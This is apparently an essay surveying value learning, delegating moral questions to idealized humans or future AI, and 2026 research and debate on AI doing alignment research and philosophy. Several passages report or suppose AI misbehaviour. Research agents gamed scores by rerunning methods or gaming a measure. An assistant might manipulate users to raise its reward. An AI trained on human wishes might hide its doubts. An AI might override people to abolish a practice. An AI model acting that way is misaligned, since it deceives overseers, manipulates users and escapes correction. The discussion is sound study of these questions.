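D wins whenever *w* is more than one half. An AI would send ten million undecided people to the democratic country if *w* were 0.51, and all of them to the secure one if it were 0.49. *Beyond Preferences* similarly warns of an AI that steers people into particular careers or forms of society before they have formed any preference between them.

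The AI could instead choose arbitrarily or ask the person. *The Specification Trap* objects that an AI choosing arbitrarily can't claim to follow human values, and that asking about every decision is impractical. The first objection seems too strong, because if neither country is better, the AI can't pick the worse one. People may still mind that the AI made the choice for them, which is a good reason to ask. Asking is impractical only if such choices are common, and most of what an assistant does probably doesn't involve them. A powerful AI might also be able to create a country that scores (9, 9), which beats both. This is Drexler's argument on a small scale, and it works until the AI runs out of improvements that sacrifice nothing.

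*The Specification Trap* relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On this view, there are no correct weights for trading one off against the other. *Beyond Preferences* requires only the weaker claim that people's preferences are sometimes incomplete, and it cites experiments in which they were.

Armstrong's programme tries to settle conflicts between people's preferences by using their preferences about those preferences. *The Specification Trap* argues that these higher preferences conflict as well, so the designers must either stop somewhere arbitrary or keep appealing to higher preferences forever. Armstrong stops at a default method that he chose. This would be damaging if he claimed to have discovered the correct values, but he claims only to construct adequate ones. Still, he can only hope that stopping elsewhere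 would also have given acceptable results.

### From what people do to what an AI ought to do

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. *The Specification Trap* applies this to data about human choices. Someone who picks one of two answers from an AI may be expressing a deep conviction, a passing whim or a wish to fit in. They may also have misunderstood the answers, or be trying to influence what the AI does later. The recorded choice is the same in every case. In one test for young children, the child receives the tray of sweets they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even when they understand the rule, but this doesn't show that they want fewer sweets. According to the IEAI, developers also train models on preferences generated by other language models, which are even further removed from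 what people want.

This goes beyond Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which is about how to tell what people want. Even if an AI knew for certain that its user wanted to humiliate a rival, that wouldn't mean it ought to help. *Beyond Preferences* raises the same objection to expected utility theory, which covers how an agent should satisfy its preferences but not which preferences are acceptable.

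Defenders of value learning can supply the missing premise. They might say that an AI ought to help people get what they would want if they were better informed, and then use data to find out what that is. *Beyond Preferences* suggests doing this by treating people's errors as the result of using limited time and memory sensibly. An AI would then give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer. *The Specification Trap* replies that such premises only move the gap. That is true, but every proposal for how an AI should behave needs a premise of this kind, so the criticism mainly affects people who think data alone is enough.

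*Beyond Preferences* starts from its own premise that an AI should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good assistant, for example, would not pretend to know which country its user should move to, and might refuse to help humiliate someone. This makes the source of the "ought" more explicit than a utility function does. But somebody still has to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if the participants can't agree.

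*The Specification Trap* proposes AI systems that can keep revising the concepts they use to understand values. It argues that regular retraining is not enough, because it only gives the AI "a fresher dead snapshot" to optimize until the next update. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such systems can be built, and it does not claim to prove that every fixed account of values must fail.

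### How far the criticisms reach

Ambitious value learning is the most vulnerable to this objection, because even unlimited data cannot reveal a utility function that does not exist. The objection does not rule out a weaker version, in which the function only has to lead to a future people would be glad to have. Synthesis already has this weaker aim, and its added assumptions are explicit, but it still has to assign relative weights to freedom and security for someone who has no definite weights.

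Assistance games also assume that everyone has some utility function, so an AI can misread a person who has none. Suppose someone in the emigration example picks D and S equally often. An AI using a standard model would infer that the two are equally good and expect a small improvement to D to make the person favor it. If it doesn't, the AI can only conclude that the person chooses very erratically. Designers could represent the hidden goal as a pair of scores like (9, 2), but they would then have to say what the AI should do when neither option is better.

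Narrow value learning holds up best against these criticisms. *Beyond Preferences* accepts learned rewards for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. *The Specification Trap* likewise says a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. Two of the strongest criticisms of value learning therefore give Shah some support, although he would still need a premise about when an AI ought to do what its user wants.

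The support weakens when one assistant handles many narrow tasks. Suppose it typically earns a reward of 0.9 for a grocery order and 0.4 for a tax return. Even if it has learned each task perfectly, it can increase its total reward by persuading its user to order more groceries and put off the taxes. *Beyond Preferences* suggests giving the AI preferences within each task but none between one sequence of tasks and another, though nobody yet knows how to do this at scale. Such an AI would have a preferential gap of its own, which would remove its reason to influence what people ask it to do.

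## Whether the postponed question can be handed to wiser people or later AI

Nobody has to decide today how an AI should weigh freedom against security if the question can be left to better-qualified judges later. These might be people who have had ideal conditions for reflection, or AI systems that are better at philosophy than anyone now alive.

### Idealized people who check their own work

Armstrong worried that social pressure and other foreseeable failures could spoil a long reflection. A commenter on "Why we need a theory of human values" replied that the idealized people could foresee those failures too. If they suspected that one charismatic member was swaying everybody, they could have part of the group work in isolation and then compare the results. On this view, they would look for and fix any flaw that somebody can name today, so naming one is no reason to solve the problem now.

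Armstrong called this an "almost fully general counterargument", because it lets researchers pass any problem to wiser versions of themselves. He had found some of the dangers himself and did not trust idealized versions of other people to find them, or to find them before altering their own minds. He didn't think he was special in this, so other people would presumably notice dangers he had missed. But including all of them in the idealized group would make it more likely to fail because of its social dynamics.

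The commenter asked what made the present a better time to solve the problem, and thought that any advantage today's people have would matter more than any particular solution they produce. Armstrong answered that people understand the pressures on them now much better than those on simulated people in the future, and agree more with their present values than with those their future selves might have. He therefore wanted to work on values early and leave technical problems to the future selves.

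His answer is persuasive about changes that happen during the reflection, such as a group talking itself into something like a cult, but less so about mistakes people already make. People in every period have preferred their own values to their descendants', and a slaveholder in 1800 could have used the same argument to justify settling human values before the abolitionists won. Armstrong's more modest conclusion, that delegation is useful but not enough, is more convincing. He thought the wiser people would do better if today's researchers worked out whom to choose, how to organize them and exactly what to ask.

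### Whom to ask, and what to ask them

"The Value Definition Problem", an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a similar point about delegation in general. It discusses what researchers should have an AI aim for, given that they are trying to build one that does what they intend. It orders the possible answers by how much they leave the AI to work out. At one end, programmers write the utility function themselves. Further along, the AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. At the far end, the AI gets an instruction such as "be nice".

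Bostrom argued for leaving as much of the reasoning as possible to the AI, because a superintelligence's beliefs will probably be more accurate than people's. This also gives programmers fewer chances to make a mistake. But telling an AI to "do what I mean" doesn't help when people don't know what they mean, however intelligent the AI is. Telling it to follow people's eventual conclusions is more definite, but designers still have to decide which people, how long they should deliberate and whether they may change their own minds along the way.

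Shah, who reviewed the essay for his newsletter, also wanted to postpone most of the work, but he preferred to leave it to future humans and not build a particular procedure for finding values into the AI. The essay's author replied that this was a procedure too, and that somebody would still have to decide how the delegation worked. Shah thought this decision could be very small. If researchers learned to build AI that helps almost any operator, everyone got one, and the AIs ended scarcity, people could then work out together what they care about, long after powerful AI arrived.

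Shah's example shows that nobody has to design a simulated parliament, but it depends on everyone getting an AI. If ten companies controlled all the AIs, the same policy of waiting would leave the question to those companies. Shah could reply that the choice of how to delegate may hardly matter, because many ways might turn out fine. That is true if people who start from different positions reach similar conclusions, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

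### How philosophy makes progress

Anyone who delegates the question also needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, which is why Dai thinks the task requires metaphilosophy. In *The argument from philosophical difficulty*, Dai (2019) compared several ways humanity might deal with the philosophical questions that will shape its future. People might answer many of them before developing the most powerful technology, or they might learn how philosophy works, program the method into an AI and let it answer the rest. Dai found drawbacks in every route and thought none offered an easy way to make AI safe.

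People know roughly why science works. Theories make predictions, and observations can contradict them. People have made progress in philosophy too, but nobody can write down the procedure. Dai is therefore suspicious of the assumption that the same AI methods will happen to work equally well for both.

The skills may overlap more than this suggests. Philosophers and scientists both have to reason precisely, notice confusion and turn it into a useful question. An AI that became very good at science might learn to do philosophy along the way, though it would probably learn philosophy later, since companies have a more direct reason to pay for science.

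There may also be no correct way to do philosophy, only habits that people have picked up. One commenter thought this would make Dai's question more urgent, because people would have to choose which habits they endorse before delegating to anything smarter than themselves.

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, takes that possibility seriously but draws a milder conclusion. Carlsmith expects a sufficiently advanced AI to know how people would extend their concepts to new cases, but thinks it is harder to get the AI to extend them in ways people would endorse. Still, people don't have to solve philosophy now, or even know what solving it would look like, because they only need to "take the next few steps well". They could begin with AI that doesn't try to escape human control. This takes little philosophical sophistication, since almost everybody agrees that killing people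 and lying about one's motives are wrong. That AI could then help them prepare for harder questions, such as how to divide up space.

Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. Any advanced AI that helps with this work will be able to manipulate the people it works with, so it needs a good concept of manipulation from the start. The exception is substantial because the plan relies on people's judgement at every step.

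### Problems that decision-makers do not notice

Leaving questions for later also assumes somebody will remember to ask them. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Dai called a problem legible if company leaders and governments can easily understand it, and illegible otherwise. Leaders probably won't release an AI while they can see an unsolved problem, but they may release one with a problem they don't understand. Suppose an assistant sometimes reveals passwords and also slowly makes its users more dogmatic. A company will hold it back because of the passwords. If safety researchers fix the leak, the company will release the assistant sooner, with the other problem unsolved.

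Dai concluded that work on very legible problems may do little good or even some harm, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as valuable as solving it. One commenter doubted that leaders stop even for obvious problems. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Dai also mentioned Christiano's argument that researchers may have to solve some legible problems before they can make progress on less legible ones. Both objections weaken the case against ordinary safety work, but neither is a reason to think leaders will notice the philosophical problems by themselves.

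The sceptic also asked why most of Dai's philosophical problems could not wait until people had a corrigible AI. Dai pointed to the earlier worry that people's moral views are partly a product of status-seeking. The sceptic agreed this was a difficulty, because public pressure could make a corrigible AI replace right answers with wrong ones, and proposed that society raise everyone's standard of living, search the world for philosophical talent with a validated test, and let the winners work in isolation. Society could form 20 such groups, choose one at random and act on that group's conclusions only after 30 years.

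The delay and the random choice would make the philosophers harder to bribe. But the proposal validates the test by checking that its rankings of philosophers match those of outside assessors, so somebody has to choose the assessors. Another commenter said this only moved the problem to whatever system controls the AI.

A few days later, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai listed problems of this kind that Dai had spent years trying to explain. After making the list, Dai felt somewhat hopeless about ever making them all clear to the people who matter. One remaining hope was that future AI advisers would understand them, but that again depends on AI being good at philosophy.

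### AI research with a score to improve

By 2026, researchers could test part of this hope directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do alignment research on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, checked the model's scores on three to five tests, and then tried again.

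The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If a model went from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, the share was 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. The tests were combined by taking the geometric mean of the shares, so a method that reached 90% on two tests and 0% on a third scored zero overall. This kept the agents from neglecting a difficult test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities.

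The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the human researchers 20%. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents.

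The contest was uneven because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore saw the contest as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests and AI searches for methods that pass them.

Even with a score, people have to watch for cheating. Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier result. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes a separate project in which a researcher who knew the task well failed to notice that an AI worker had spent part of its time gaming the measure.

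### Choosing between proposals without a score

AI did much worse when it had to judge which research was worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals that Claude had written. Four researchers rated each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was very confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time.

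The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would average 50%, and about 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The models had trouble partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 affected pairs. Future models may therefore close much of the gap.

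*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some evidence against the claim, which a defender of delegation might make, that the models disagreed with the experts because the models had better judgement. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compared with the papers researchers published in 2026. The models found many of the same topics and methods but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas matched no human paper. The experts could also be wrong, and no test based on human agreement can show that an AI has better judgement than people.

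Before discussion, the researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave. Experiments could eventually settle many of these disagreements. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and the likelihood of success differently, which is a disagreement about values.

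### What a proof has that a theory of values lacks

AI has been most impressive where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The model had already helped solve long-open problems in mathematics.

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Because it only applies those rules, it can check the work of an AI far more capable than any mathematician. Developers can also train an AI with it by having the AI attempt a problem a million times and rewarding whatever passes. No program can similarly check an argument about whether it is acceptable to copy people's minds if the copies lose their memories.

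Researchers could score an AI on questions of value, but they would have to decide what to measure, and that choice would matter more the better the AI was at raising its score. If they rewarded it for accounts of human values that people accept, it could improve its score by becoming more persuasive. If they rewarded it for matching what people choose, they would run into Armstrong's problem that measures disagree in unfamiliar situations.

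Agreement between people might substitute for a check, and *TASTE* offers some encouragement. After discussion, the ratings that researchers felt strongly about matched those of people outside the conversation 68% of the time, so the improvement was not just one partner persuading the other. Agreement over all the ratings was 49% after discussion, so discussion alone did not help. People's confidence after hearing objections seems to have been informative. Something similar might work for moral questions, but people who share a culture can independently make the same mistake.

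Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, accepts in *Can AI do philosophy?* (August 2026) that philosophical answers are generally impossible to verify, but still thinks it reasonably likely that AI can do philosophy well. The following month, on a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, he discussed possible methods, such as training several AIs to reason by different rules and seeing whether they reach the same conclusions, or having AIs design tests for their successors. The interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that having AIs evaluate themselves in this way would work well enough for the plan.

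Carlsmith thinks short-term forecasts could help, because people can grade them and so learn whether an AI reasons well about things they can't yet observe. But ethics never provides that kind of feedback. Even if everyone came to agree on a moral question, that would not show they were right.

Alignment training could make the problem worse. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* starts from the premise that a good philosopher today should be unsure what values are. Such a philosopher can't be certain that an AI ought to serve humans, because there might be moral truths that conflict with what humans want. Training an AI to be fully committed to human wishes may therefore teach it to suppress or hide its doubts. One reply suggested having one system do philosophical research while others follow instructions. That would remove some of the pressure on the research system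 to hide its doubts, but people would still have to judge its conclusions.

### The November 2026 dispute

The question became public on 25 November 2026, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which described an argument among AI companies about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. The article reported that some people at Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced systems could eventually take over some decisions. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control".

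Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it do particular jobs. His examples in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, and he thought more independence for AI in such jobs was often clearly desirable.

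Amodei's examples are mostly jobs whose results people can check. A clinical trial can show whether a drug works, even if nobody understands how the AI designed it, but it can't show how much a health service should pay to extend one patient's life by a year. The two questions are hard to separate, though, because an AI that chooses which diseases to work on has already begun to answer the second. Democratic control leaves the final judgement with people, but it doesn't protect them if AI has already changed how they judge.

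Adelstein defends much more delegation than Amodei does. On the Forethought podcast, Adelstein argued that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future, and that locking in present human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale. Delegating these decisions depends on building AIs that people can trust to do moral philosophy. Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed whether people could tell if an AI were better at it than they are.

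They also discussed whether people should be able to take control back. Suppose an AI concludes that some practice almost everyone accepts is a terrible wrong, and begins to abolish it. If people can overrule the AI, they probably will, even if it is right, but if they can't, they have no protection if it is wrong.
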